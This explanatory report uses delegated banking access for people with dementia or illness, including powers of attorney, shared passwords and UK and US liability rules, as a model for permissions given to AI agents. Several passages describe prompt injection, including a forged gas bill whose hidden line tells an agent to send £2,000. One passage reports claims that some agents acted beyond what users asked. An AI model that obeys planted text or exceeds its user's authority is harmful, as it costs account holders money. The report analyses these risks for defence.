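# Delegated account access for vulnerable users as a model for AI agent permissions

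## The account holder, the delegate and the account provider

Delegated account access lets one person view or act on an account that belongs to someone else. A daughter uses it when she pays her father's gas bill from his current account, as does a neighbour who buys groceries with a housebound woman's card. Banks, courts and families developed most of the existing forms for people who are old, ill or cognitively impaired. An AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to take actions for a user, can now pay bills and place orders too. Anyone who gives an agent such a task has to decide how much access to the account to allow, as families and banks have done with human helpers for decades.

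Delegated access involves three parties. The account holder is the person who owns the account and any money in it. The delegate views or uses the account on the account holder's behalf, and can be a relative, a paid carer, a solicitor or a computer program. The account provider is the bank, health service or online platform that runs the account and decides who can access it.

Account holders mostly want help without losing control. *If I Needed Someone* (Lees, 2025), a study for the British charity the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, reports that 42% of people who have had a mental health problem have wanted a friend or relative to help with their money. Many of them felt that the official arrangements handed over too much power. Delegates want to get things done. One account holder told the institute about being in hospital and needing bills paid while their helper made three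 trips to a branch, even though the bank had already seen the original legal document.

The bank wants to know whom it is dealing with, but its staff have only a login, a signature or a voice on the telephone to tell an honest delegate from a thief. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, expects banks to offer straightforward routes for delegated access while keeping up strong safeguards against abuse. These demands conflict because each proof of identity takes the delegate time. If a family avoids the checks by sharing a PIN, the bank cannot tell who is using the cash machine.

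### Why account holders need help

Dementia is a lasting decline in memory and thinking that usually gets worse over years. Someone in the early stages may shop and pay by card without trouble, yet pay one bill twice and forget the next. A stroke causes damage suddenly and may take away speech, the use of a hand or the ability to understand a column of figures, though some of what is lost often returns over the following months.

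Mental illness affects how people manage money in more varied ways. Low mood and anxiety can keep them from going out to the shops or make phoning the bank feel impossible. They may also spend impulsively, far more than usual, or forget bills. One contributor to Lees's research, who lives with bipolar disorder, described a string of financial decisions they made during manic episodes and regretted. Another spent three months in hospital while a delegate managed everything, and believed that their credit accounts would otherwise have gone into default.

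People with low digital skill may need help managing an account even when their judgement about money is sound. *Technology Caregiving* (Chattopadhyay and Mubashshira, 2026) reviewed 36 studies of how older adults get help with everyday digital tasks such as banking and paying bills. It describes functions hidden behind layers of menus, screens that change with each update, and a reluctance to learn by trial and error, so that a person who gets stuck may repeat the same wrong steps and then give up. Because the software keeps changing, people can need help again even when their own abilities have not changed. Many older people need no help, and some give it to others. Still, according to the UK government's *Financial Inclusion Strategy* (2025), the move to digital banking risks deepening the exclusion of people who rely on in-person support, and the government is backing 350 in-person banking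 hubs.

How long the need lasts also varies. It is permanent in advanced dementia and temporary during a hospital stay. In an illness such as bipolar disorder it fluctuates, so a person may want a lot of help in March and resent any in June. The formal arrangements best fit permanent need, so many of the people who use them are old. Lees cites court statistics showing that 51% of people registering a lasting power of attorney, the main British document for handing over such decisions, are 75 or older. A 30-year-old account holder who needs someone to pay the rent for three months has to choose between a legal document designed for people in decline and an improvised arrangement.

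Help does not always require access. Chattopadhyay and Mubashshira sort help by purpose. A helper may encourage someone to try a digital service, teach them how it works, fix a problem, or take over the task. A grandson who sits beside his grandmother while she types her own password is teaching her, and he needs no permission from the bank until he starts paying the bills himself. They also observe that helpers and the people they help often disagree about what help is wanted and whether it has met the need. Such disagreements matter much more once the helper can act alone.

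### Margaret and David

In an invented example, Margaret is 79 and has early dementia. She has £12,000 in her bank account and spends about £180 a week on bills and shopping. Her son David helps her, and they are considering having an AI agent pay the bills.

Margaret is the account holder, her bank is the account provider, and David is a delegate. The AI agent would be a second delegate. Margaret ordinarily spends about £180 a week, so a helper paying for one week's needs only has to have access to that amount, but a helper with her password can reach all £12,000 in her account. Banks and courts designed most of their arrangements to reduce this excess access while still letting helpers pay essential bills.

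It also matters who gives the AI agent its instructions. The agent works directly for Margaret if she instructs it. If David does, he is passing on a power he holds only on her behalf, and the bank is then dealing with Margaret through two intermediaries, David and the agent.

### Permissions and the terms for them

Mental capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a decision, and to communicate a choice. It is specific to each decision, so Margaret may well have the capacity to decide that David should pay her gas bill but lack the capacity to decide whether to remortgage her house. In England and Wales, the legal test comes from the Mental Capacity Act 2005.

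A power of attorney is a legal document in which one person authorises another, the attorney, to act for them. (US statutes call the attorney an "agent", in a sense unrelated to AI.) An ordinary power ends if the person who granted it loses mental capacity. A lasting power, called a durable power in the US, continues after that loss, which is why most people make one.

A third-party mandate is a more limited arrangement with one bank. It lets a named person do some things on an account but not others, and it involves no court or government office. When Lees checked the websites of 18 British banks and building societies, 13 offered one. Some mandates let the delegate change standing orders and Direct Debits, and only a few came with a card.

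Scope is the set of actions, resources, amounts and times that a permission covers. An example is "Pay Margaret's gas and electricity bills from her current account, up to £150 a month, until the end of the year." An instruction like "help Mum with the bank" is too vague to define a scope. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a digital identity standards body, recommends the smallest scope that the purpose requires.

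A token is a digital credential, usually limited and short-lived, that lets software act without the user's password. If the bank issues one to a budgeting app, the app can use it to read Margaret's transactions, and the bank can cancel it without making her change her login. A token can carry a scope, but the scope seldom covers everything the account holder had in mind. Bucci and Lu regard this as a persistent problem because the credential may record that a program can perform a class of actions but omit the purpose and conditions, so the program can stay within its permission and still do something the person did not intend.

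Banks have the same problem with human delegates. An account holder can use a power of attorney to limit the attorney's withdrawals to £1,000 a month. Lees found that many online banking and card systems cannot enforce such a limit, so the attorney can then act only in a branch.

Bucci and Lu distinguish between capability, what a delegate is able to do, and authority, what the delegate has a right to do. With his mother's password, David is able to buy himself a car. He knows he doesn't have the authority to do so, and norms, rules and the prospect of being held accountable keep him within that authority. In software, someone has to build in this restriction. Otherwise, a program can do anything the system allows.

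### What an AI agent can do on an account

An AI agent carries out tasks for the user, whereas a chatbot answers questions and leaves the action to them. The Associated Press report *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the example of an agent that, beyond helping to draft an email reply, could in principle receive the message, work out what the user would want to say and send the answer without step-by-step instructions.

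Consumer products of this kind reached the market in 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the company's AI agent can open a browser, fill in forms, negotiate to lower a bill and keep working after the user has closed the app. It can pay with a single-use card number, so the seller never gets the real one. Users choose which services it connects to and whether, for instance, it may only read their email or also send it. It asks before making a purchase and keeps an audit trail of what it has done. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a similar way to pay, at first for Pro subscribers in the United States. The AI agent never has the card details, and every purchase must pass a security check.

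Some banks supply the AI agent themselves. The Next Web's *Starling launches an AI banking assistant that actually does things* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the British bank Starling gave its personal customers an assistant that sets up savings goals and organises bill payments from a spoken or typed request. According to The Paypers' *Starling Bank rolls out agentic AI financial assistant in the UK*, the assistant works inside the account, where it can create recurring transfers, and customers have to opt in. Here the account provider also supplies the delegate, which rarely happens when the helper is a son or a carer. The bank therefore knows who is acting, but the account holder has nobody independent of the bank watching the account.

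Banks are far more suspicious of outside AI agents. PYMNTS reported in *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) that by October 2026 several of the largest American banks would let these agents see a customer's account but not move money on their own. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that banks were already finding agents inside accounts, signed in with customers' own login details.

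A user who asks an AI agent to cut the household bills cannot follow every page it opens or every offer it turns down, and would gain little from the service if they had to. Margaret is in much the same position when David sorts out her electricity contract. She can see some of the results but has to trust him for the rest, and she may notice a mistake late or never. In both cases the delegate acts with the account holder's money faster, or in more detail, than the account holder can check, even if the AI agent's user is in perfect health. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a healthy user who becomes suspicious can spend an evening with the audit trail and work out what happened, and Margaret may not be able to.

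Bucci and Lu also argue that human delegates can use judgement to interpret an unclear instruction, ask what it meant or decline to act, while automated systems act as far as their rules permit. That describes older software better than the products of 2026, which interpret vague requests and ask questions. Their practical advice still applies. An AI agent works out its approach as it goes, so nobody can list in advance every permission a task will need, and the limits people do set must be explicit.

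### Three differences between an AI agent and a human helper

An AI agent can act faster than a human delegate and work in many accounts at once. David might pay four bills on a Sunday afternoon, and if he has misread one, Margaret or the bank has some chance of catching the mistake before he pays the next. An agent can send payments within seconds of each other, and copies of the same program, all prone to the same error, may be working in thousands of other accounts. The speed is also useful, because a program can read every line of every statement, which few human delegates do.

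An AI agent also cannot be punished, because it has no savings, liberty or relationships to lose. The law of delegation relies throughout on the delegate having such things. If David misuses Margaret's money, a court can order him to hand over his savings or send him to prison, and his sister might stop speaking to him. An AI agent's maker can retrain or withdraw it, and a court may be able to make the maker pay, but this puts pressure on a company that isn't closely involved with Margaret's account, and only after the money has gone.

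Finally, AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in an email, web page or document in the hope that the agent will mistake it for an instruction. People fall for forged invoices too, but a forger has to deceive David about a fact, such as which account belongs to the gas company. David still knows that the gas company does not give him orders. An AI agent receives Margaret's request and the gas bill through the same channel, as text, and may fail to distinguish them. If the bill contains a line telling it to send £2,000 to a new account, the agent might treat that line as a request from her. In Muse, a separate program that Meta calls the Sentinel has to approve whatever goes out to the internet, and it asks the user for permission when needed. If the user is Margaret, that last safeguard depends on her noticing that the payment is wrong.

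## Shared passwords, separate credentials and who bears the loss

David can pay Margaret's gas bill in two ways. He can log in to the banking app with her username and password, and the bank's computers will treat him as Margaret. Or the bank can give him his own login, linked to her account, so that he signs in as David and acts for her. The choice determines what the bank can limit, record and cancel, and often who loses the money when a payment goes wrong.

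### Signing in as somebody else

A credential is whatever a person or program presents to prove who they are, such as a password, a card with its PIN, or a token. Anyone who enters Margaret's password can do everything she can do with her account, including change the phone number that receives the bank's fraud warnings. If David had his own credential, the bank could limit its scope to, say, bill payments of up to £150 a month.

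Sharing also ruins the audit trail. Suppose David, his sister and a paid carer all know the password, and £400 goes missing. The bank's log shows that "Margaret" signed in nine times that week, but not which of the four people made the transfer. This also hurts honest helpers, because David cannot show that he didn't take the money.

If the family then wants to shut the carer out, Margaret has to change the password, which also shuts out David and his sister until she gives them the new one. She may have typed the old password for ten years and, with early dementia, may never learn another. A bank that had issued separate credentials could cancel the carer's without affecting anyone else's.

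A less obvious risk of sharing passwords comes from the one-time codes that many banks text to a customer's phone as a second proof of identity. A son who signs in to his mother's account from his own house has to ring her and ask her to read out the code. After a few months she is used to reading out codes over the telephone, which is what fraudsters posing as her bank will ask her to do.

### How many helpers share credentials

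Some of the most detailed recent figures for Britain come from *Hidden Heroes* (2026), a study by LINK, which runs the country's main cash machine network. YouGov surveyed 849 adults online between December 2025 and February 2026, all of whom had helped someone with banking or money in the previous year. Of these, 54% had no formal authority to help; 42% had some, ranging from a power of attorney to a payment card in their own name; and the rest did not know.

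Helpers often assist without borrowing a password. About half (49%) said they sit alongside while the other person signs in, and 21% give advice without seeing the account. But 26% said the person shares passwords or security codes with them, 17% sign in on the person's behalf from their own device, and 13% borrow a security device such as a card reader. These groups overlap because respondents could choose several answers.

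LINK found that helpers with formal authority were more likely than those without it to have been given passwords or codes. The rate was 19% among the 456 helpers without formal authority and 26% across the whole sample, which implies about a third among everyone else, nearly all of whom had some official standing. People with a lasting power of attorney, in particular, were more likely to use the other person's security details.

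LINK's explanation is that attorneys fall back on the password because banks give them poor digital access. Another possible reason is that attorneys often help people whose condition is more serious. A woman with advanced dementia, for example, cannot sign in while her daughter sits beside her. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the survey cannot separate them.

LINK warns that its sample is not nationally representative, so the percentages are uncertain. The 26% figure could be too low, because helpers may be reluctant to admit to breaking the bank's rules. It could also be too high, because an online survey misses people who rarely use the internet, and they presumably do less online banking for others.

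Lees found that 22% of people with mental health problems had shared a PIN or an online login with someone else. Among those who had let another person use their banking services, 65% had done so without formal authorisation. LINK also cites Project Nemo, a British campaign for disability inclusion in finance, which found that 87% of people with learning disabilities relied on informal workarounds. That figure covers a variety of practices, so it is not directly comparable with Lees's 22% for shared PINs and logins.

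*Unofficial Proxies* (Latulipe, Dsouza and Cumbers, 2022) describes relatives and friends who help older adults with their banking without the bank's knowledge, often by signing in as the older person.

### Why people share passwords

Sharing a password is free and takes a few seconds, while the official routes can take months. One woman in Yorkshire told LINK that she had managed her father's finances for 11 months after his stroke. The lasting power of attorney had been slow to set up, and she then had difficulty getting his bank to process it. Lees found that 39% of people who had handled someone's finances through an official route had a bad experience doing so. Their complaints included long, complicated procedures, steps they could complete only in person, and bank staff who did not know the process.

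The official routes can also hand over more power than a person wants to give when they only need help through one bad month. More limited tools exist, such as carers' cards and alerts to a trusted person, but Lees found that most of the banks in the study did not offer them. Even an attorney whose paperwork is in order may have no suitable way to sign in. One man asked LINK for a banking app designed for powers of attorney, because banks currently fit attorneys into the system for personal customers.

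People who share passwords often know that it is risky. Lees reports that some accept the risk because they see no other way to get help. Helpers worry too. One woman in London told LINK that she feared people would blame her if something went wrong. Even a well-meaning helper who breaks the bank's terms can be in a difficult legal position.

A ban on password-sharing therefore does little by itself to stop it. Margaret's bills still fall due, and David will keep signing in as his mother if the bank offers him nothing better. The ban does give the bank an argument for refusing a refund later. British regulation instead encourages banks to give helpers better access. Under its Consumer Duty, a set of rules on how firms treat their customers, the Financial Conduct Authority expects a bank to give an authorised helper the same level of support as the customer. Letting Margaret pay bills from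 home but sending her attorney to a branch is hard to reconcile with that standard.

### AI agents inside customers' accounts

In October 2026 American banks faced the same problem with software. The widely repeated story that AI agents were operating freely in customers' accounts began with Mills's Axios article of 22 October. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, published the next day, relied on that article and an interview with Mills, so it adds little independent confirmation.

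Mills's article draws on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The better supported of its two claims is that customers were giving AI agents their usernames and passwords, which most banks' terms prohibit. A Chase spokesperson responded by telling customers not to give those details to anyone. People who already share passwords with their relatives could also be expected to share them with an agent.

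More alarmingly, the article reports claims that some AI agents had contacted bank call centres or tried to do things their users had apparently not asked for. Mills gives no count of these cases and describes no particular loss. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks named in the article, said it had not observed rogue AI agents on its platforms. Mills's sources also said that many banks cannot tell whether a user is directing an AI agent's activity. If so, a bank that sees an odd transfer cannot reliably tell whether the AI agent misbehaved or the customer gave an odd instruction, because the shared password hides the evidence.

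Several banks had already acted by the time the article appeared. On 14 October, Bank of America told CNBC that it was limiting AI agents' access to consumer deposits until it had worked out who was liable for payments the agents authorise (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). JPMorgan Chase announced a block during its quarterly results call. Citi said outside AI agents could not log in to customers' accounts or make transactions in them. PYMNTS reported that the brokerage Charles Schwab was turning away Meta's Muse dozens of times a week. Mills said Morgan Stanley had also begun blocking outside AI agents.

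Citi still lets customers give certain companies read-only access through open banking, which connects a company to the account through a dedicated channel without needing the password. One man in LINK's survey wanted something similar for families, an easy way to give a trusted relative view-only access.

Sharing a password with an AI agent carries risks that sharing it with David does not. David keeps it in his head or on a piece of paper, but an agent may pass it through the systems of the company that runs it, where a single break-in could expose many customers' passwords. Prompt injection might also get the agent to type the password into a fraudulent website. A stolen token that can only read transactions and expires in an hour does less damage than a stolen password.

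### Giving the AI agent its own credential

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way for an AI agent to identify itself and prove whom it is acting for. The method builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards for issuing tokens to apps and for signing in to one website with an account from another.

The proposal uses three linked tokens. A user ID token identifies the person and comes from an identity provider, an organisation that has checked who the person is. An agent ID token identifies the AI agent and can include details such as its capabilities and limits. A delegation token links the other two. It records that the user authorises the agent to do certain things under certain conditions, and it carries a digital signature that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If a thief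 changed a limit of £150 to £15,000, the signature would no longer match.

Suppose Margaret wants an AI agent to pay her gas and electricity bills. She proves her identity, chooses the agent, and approves a delegation token that covers those two bills, up to £150 a month, until the end of the year. When a gas bill for £92 arrives, the agent sends the bank a payment request with its tokens. The bank checks that the signatures are genuine, that the tokens refer to Margaret and this agent, and that the permission is still valid and covers a £92 gas payment. Then it pays the bill and records that the agent paid it on Margaret's behalf.

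This restores most of what password-sharing takes away. The bank can enforce the limit, tell the AI agent's payments from Margaret's own, and cancel the agent's access without changing her password. It also narrows a gap that speakers discussed at a banking conference in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what an AI agent spent without seeing what the shopper had authorised. A delegation token shows the bank at least part of that authorisation before the money leaves the account.

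The token cannot hold all of Margaret's instructions, as Bucci and Lu warned. She may have told the AI agent to "pay the gas bill if it looks right", but the bank's computers cannot check whether a bill looks right. South and colleagues recommend translating instructions in ordinary language into structured permissions that people can review and machines can enforce. Even then, a forged gas bill for £92 might pass every check, because the tokens prove only that Margaret authorised the AI agent to pay gas bills, not that this bill is real. The bank could catch the forgery only if the permission also named the gas company's account.

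The proposal becomes harder to apply when David sets up the AI agent. The bank then needs proof that Margaret authorised David and that David authorised the agent. If Margaret's authorisation is a paper power of attorney, the bank's computer cannot check it each time a payment request comes in. David may be tempted to sign in with his mother's password and approve the delegation token as her. Every signature would then be genuine, but the record would falsely show Margaret authorising software she may never have heard of. Separate credentials for AI agents work properly only if the people behind them have separate credentials too.

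### Whether a provider has to let an AI agent in

A good credential is useless if the account provider refuses it. In the best-known American court case on this point, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can sign in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon complained that Comet entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and was disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that the assistant acts for the user and should have the user's permissions.

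In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies during the case. The judge thought Amazon was likely to win because Comet had permission from users but not from Amazon. Perplexity appealed, and the appeals court put the order on hold.

Amazon could rely on an earlier decision of the same appeals court, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and Facebook users gave it their logins. The court held that the users' consent was not enough once Facebook had told the company in writing to stay out. It compared Power Ventures to someone who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box and the friend's permission to open it, but who arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can throw that person out and forbid them to return.

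The argument for giving providers this power is good where money is involved. A bank often has to refund a customer whose money is stolen, so it has a direct interest in who can access the account. It has not tested the AI agent, may not know which company made it, and cannot see what the user told it to do. A flaw in one popular product could affect thousands of accounts within hours. The user's consent does not solve these problems, because the user usually knows even less about the software than the bank does.

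The case for users starts with the fact that the money belongs to the account holder, and people have always been able to appoint others to act for them. A bank cannot ignore a valid power of attorney just because it dislikes the person appointed. An AI agent may let somebody who cannot use a screen, or who finds banking apps overwhelming, manage alone instead of handing everything to a relative. If each provider can refuse every outside AI agent, customers can use only the ones that their bank or shop supplies, and these may serve the provider's interests first.

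That last worry has some basis. According to Albu, American lenders have told regulators that AI agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Customers would gain and banks would lose cheap funding. PYMNTS noted that JPMorgan was also building its own service for moving spare cash. A bank can have both an honest security concern and a commercial motive, and an outsider will struggle to tell how much each contributed to a ban.

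Open banking law can require banks to give other companies access to accounts without requiring them to admit every company. Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must let an authorised company read an account or start a payment when the customer consents. The company has to identify itself, and the bank can refuse it for good reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised access. In the United States, Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers, which the Act defines to include agents acting for individuals, a right to their financial data but no right to move money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote a rule in 2024 to put that section into effect, banks challenged it in court, and the bureau reopened it in 2025.

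The British approach seems the better model for AI agents. A bank has strong reason to refuse a program that poses as Margaret, because it cannot limit or even recognise such a program. It has less reason to refuse an AI agent that uses its own credential, stays within a scope the bank can enforce, and comes from a company that can pay for its mistakes. A bank that still refused would need a more specific objection than that the program is an AI agent.

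### Who bears the loss in the United States

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, is the main US rule on losses from consumer accounts. A customer whose card is stolen can lose at most $50 if she reports it within two business days of discovering the loss, and up to $500 if she reports it later. She can lose more if she fails to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. Carelessness does not raise these limits, even if she wrote her PIN on the card.

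The protection covers only transfers that are "unauthorized" under Regulation E, meaning that someone other than the consumer made them without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from them. The definition generally excludes transfers by a person who was given the "access device" (the card, code or other means of getting into the account) by the consumer. This exclusion lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

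The result can be harsh for the customer. Suppose an American woman gives her nephew her card and PIN to buy $50 of groceries, and he withdraws $2,000. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, she is fully liable, even though he went far beyond what she had allowed. If a stranger had stolen the card and withdrawn the same sum, prompt reporting would have limited her loss to $50. The rule makes some sense for the bank, which had no way of knowing what she told her nephew. She has a claim against the bank only for withdrawals he makes after she gives it notice, and she has to seek the earlier loss from him.

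Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, argues that under Regulation E, sharing a password transfers liability to the customer. The American Banker opinion article *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* similarly warns that banks may not be liable for losses caused by an AI agent the customer authorised, which could leave consumers unprotected. But in *New Reg E liability the AI bought that not me*, written for a law firm, Lande (2026) thinks the spread of AI agents could dramatically increase what banks owe.

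Part of the uncertainty is that Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A bank could argue that the customer gave her password to the company that runs the AI agent, in which case the exclusion applies. It could also argue that the AI agent is only a tool, like a web browser, and that the customer made the transfer herself. She bears the loss if either argument succeeds. She has a better argument if the AI agent never had her password and paid in some other way, or if a criminal was behind the transfer.

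Margaret's chance of a refund under the law may depend on how a hacker takes her money, even though she is equally innocent either way. If the hacker steals her password from the AI company and uses it to log in, this looks like ordinary theft because she never gave the hacker the password, and the normal limits on her loss should apply. If the hacker instead uses prompt injection to make the AI agent send the money, the transfer comes from a program she let in, and the bank can say that the agent merely exceeded its authority, as the nephew did. She might answer that a criminal used fraud to take control of her access.

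### The banks' new terms

Banks have begun using contracts to settle these questions in their own favour. PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reported on 20 November that Citi had changed its online agreement to make customers responsible for what outside AI agents do on their behalf. Citi's terms hold the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). The same report says that PNC and Citizens had made similar changes, and that new terms at Wells Fargo would apply from 24 November.

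A bank cannot contract out of Regulation E, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids agreements that waive consumers' rights under it. If a hacker steals the password and a court considers the transfer unauthorised, the bank must follow the statutory limits on the customer's liability, regardless of its terms. The new clauses matter most where the law is unclear. They may also discourage claims that would have succeeded, since a customer who reads that she is responsible for everything her AI agent does may never ask for a refund.

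PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported in December that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents are fair. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect AI agents' transactions to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

Even a provider that welcomes AI agents may make the user bear the loss. The brokerage Robinhood offers accounts designed for AI agents, with the money kept separate and a button that shuts the agent off. But its terms make the user accept "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", as American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports. These terms are easier to defend than Citi's, because a Robinhood customer can decide in advance how much to put at risk, whereas a customer who has shared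 a bank password risks the whole account.

### Who bears the loss in Britain

In Britain, under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer did not consent to. After a theft, the customer may have to bear the first £35, but she can lose the whole amount if she failed, deliberately or through gross negligence, to keep her security details safe. Handing over a PIN is deliberate, so the bank can cite it as a reason to refuse a refund. The bank may also argue that she gave the helper apparent authority, meaning that she made it appear to the bank that the helper was entitled to act for her. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides disputes between customers and banks, can take account of the circumstances, including why a vulnerable person needed the help.

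Britain has separate rules for people who are tricked into making a payment themselves. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. A bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, but not if she was vulnerable in a way that affected her ability to protect herself. Margaret would have a strong claim if a caller pretending to be from the gas company persuaded her to send him £2,000.

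Margaret's position is less clear if the fraudster deceives her AI agent. The reimbursement rules describe a criminal who deceives or manipulates a consumer into transferring money, but Margaret may have been asleep when her agent made the payment. One could argue that the criminal deceived her through the software she relied on, but nobody wrote the rules with that in mind. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the British security think tank RUSI, asks who should bear such a loss and argues that regulation has not yet caught up. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, also listed consent, disputes and liability among the biggest issues for payments by AI agents, in remarks quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

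### Margaret's £2,000

Suppose Margaret gives her son David her password and David gives it to an AI agent. A forged gas bill arrives with a hidden instruction to send £2,000 to a new account, and the AI agent obeys. The bank's log shows Margaret signing in with the correct password and making a payment. The bank can refuse a refund because she shared her security details. She can reply that she trusted her son, not a piece of software, and that she never agreed to pay a stranger. To judge between them, the ombudsman would have to reconstruct what Margaret told David, which she may not remember, and what David told the AI agent.

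Now suppose the AI agent has its own credential, with a limit of £150 a month on gas and electricity. It follows the same hidden instruction, and the bank refuses the payment because £2,000 is over the limit. If the bank lets the payment through by mistake, Margaret has a much better claim, because the bank had a record of what she had consented to and paid anyway. A forged bill for £140 could still get through, and who should bear that loss remains open to argument, but it would be much smaller than £2,000.

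## Powers of attorney: what a grant covers and what duties come with it

A separate login lets the bank tell David from his mother, but someone still has to decide what he may do with it. A power of attorney usually settles this when a delegate takes on broad responsibilities. The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG), which registers these documents in England and Wales, received more than 1.58 million applications in 2025–26.

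A power of attorney combines a grant with a set of duties. The grant lists what the attorney may do, so David can't sell Margaret's house if the grant doesn't cover it. The duties govern how he uses the powers he has. Even if the grant lets him choose her gas supplier, he breaks his duties by picking an expensive one because a friend works there.

American and English law structure powers of attorney differently. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), a group of lawyers appointed by state governments, drafted the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) as a model for state law. More than half of the US states have enacted it in some form. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* created the lasting power of attorney.

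### Signing, witnesses and registration

Under the Uniform Act, an American can grant a power of attorney by signing the document herself or telling someone to sign it in her presence. It takes effect at once unless she chooses a later date or event. She does not have to register it or use a notary, an official who checks identities and confirms signatures. But if she does use a notary, the law presumes that her signature is genuine, and banks come under pressure to accept the document.

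The requirements are far greater in England and Wales. Under Schedule 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, Margaret must confirm on an official form that David's authority should continue if she loses mental capacity, and David must confirm that he understands his duties. Both sign in front of witnesses. An independent certificate provider then states that Margaret understands the document and that nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to make her sign. As the attorney, David cannot fill this role. The Public Guardian allows time for objections before registering the document, and David has no authority under it until it is registered. Anyone who knowingly lies in the application can go to prison for up to two years.

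The certificate is only as reliable as the person who signs it. Rose (2026), in *Fraudster turned will writer "should not have certified LPAs"*, reported that the Court of Protection had cancelled six lasting powers of attorney because the certificate provider was a convicted fraudster. The provider's membership of the Society of Will Writers would have reassured most families.

The *Powers of Attorney Act 2023* provides for identity checks and lets only the account holder apply for registration. It also makes an electronic register entry sufficient proof of the document's contents. These changes had not come into force by April 2026. Scotland plans a public online register for spring 2027. According to MoneySavingExpert (2026), it will show who the attorney is, whether they have financial powers and when those powers expire. A bank's computer could in principle check such a register before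 each payment, which it cannot do with a paper document in David's desk.

People usually authorise an AI agent by clicking a button. The click doesn't show whether Margaret understood what she was allowing or whether David was pressuring her, both of which a certificate provider has to consider. An independent check would be excessive for an agent that can spend £20 on groceries, but reasonable for one that can move her savings.

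### Ordinary powers and dangerous powers

Margaret could give David a general power over all her finances or a limited one that covers only her gas and electricity. NCCUSL included a form in the Uniform Act so that people could do either without drafting their own legal language. The form lists 13 subjects, such as banking, taxes and insurance, and the account holder initials the ones she wants or a single line that covers them all.

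An account holder who initials a subject on the form grants much more than the label suggests. "Taxes" covers signing returns, paying what is due and contesting the bill. Every subject also includes supporting powers, such as hiring an accountant, settling a claim and reading mail or email meant for the account holder. This keeps the form short and gives each phrase a fixed meaning, but many people probably don't realise how much they are granting.

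Section 201 treats the more dangerous powers separately. An attorney may do these things only if the document expressly allows them:

- create, change or end a trust;
- make gifts;
- create or change survivorship rights, under which a surviving co-owner automatically takes the whole of a shared asset;
- change who receives an account, pension or insurance policy when the account holder dies;
- pass the attorney's authority on to someone else;
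- give up the account holder's right to a survivor's pension;
- use powers that the account holder holds on behalf of other people, for instance as a trustee;
- refuse property such as an inheritance, in states that choose to include this.

These acts can shrink the account holder's property or change who inherits it. The attorney cannot do any of them even if she grants the power to do everything she could do herself. The form prints a caution above the list and has no single line that covers every item, so she has to initial each one. NCCUSL's drafters drew on a survey with 371 responses, mostly from lawyers in this field, in which more than 70% wanted gifts to need express permission.

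Express permission to make gifts still comes with limits unless the account holder changes them. Each recipient can get no more than the yearly exemption from federal gift tax ($19,000 in 2026), and every gift must fit what the attorney knows of the account holder's objectives. An attorney who is not her spouse, ancestor or descendant cannot use the power to benefit himself unless the document allows it.

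English law is stricter about gifts. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an attorney can give reasonable presents to the account holder's family and friends on customary occasions such as birthdays and weddings, and reasonable sums to charities she might have supported. David could send his daughter £50 from Margaret's account for her birthday. He would have to ask the Court of Protection before giving her £5,000 towards a car.

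The American two-level design would suit AI agents well. A bank could let Margaret approve everyday bill payments with one tap, but ask her separately about each power that could do lasting harm. These powers would include adding a payee, raising a limit, borrowing money, changing the phone number for fraud warnings and giving another program access. A phrase like "full access" would not cover any of them. The weakness is that people in a hurry approve whatever is in front of them, just as they can initial every line of the American form, so the list of dangerous powers has to be short enough to read.

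### Binding instructions and preferences

The English form has one box for instructions, which the attorney must follow, and another for preferences, which he should bear in mind. "David must not sell my house while I am living in it" is an instruction. Margaret may one day need her money for care, so "I would like to keep giving to the lifeboats" belongs under preferences. If the Public Guardian thinks an instruction would not work legally, the Court of Protection decides whether to strike it out.

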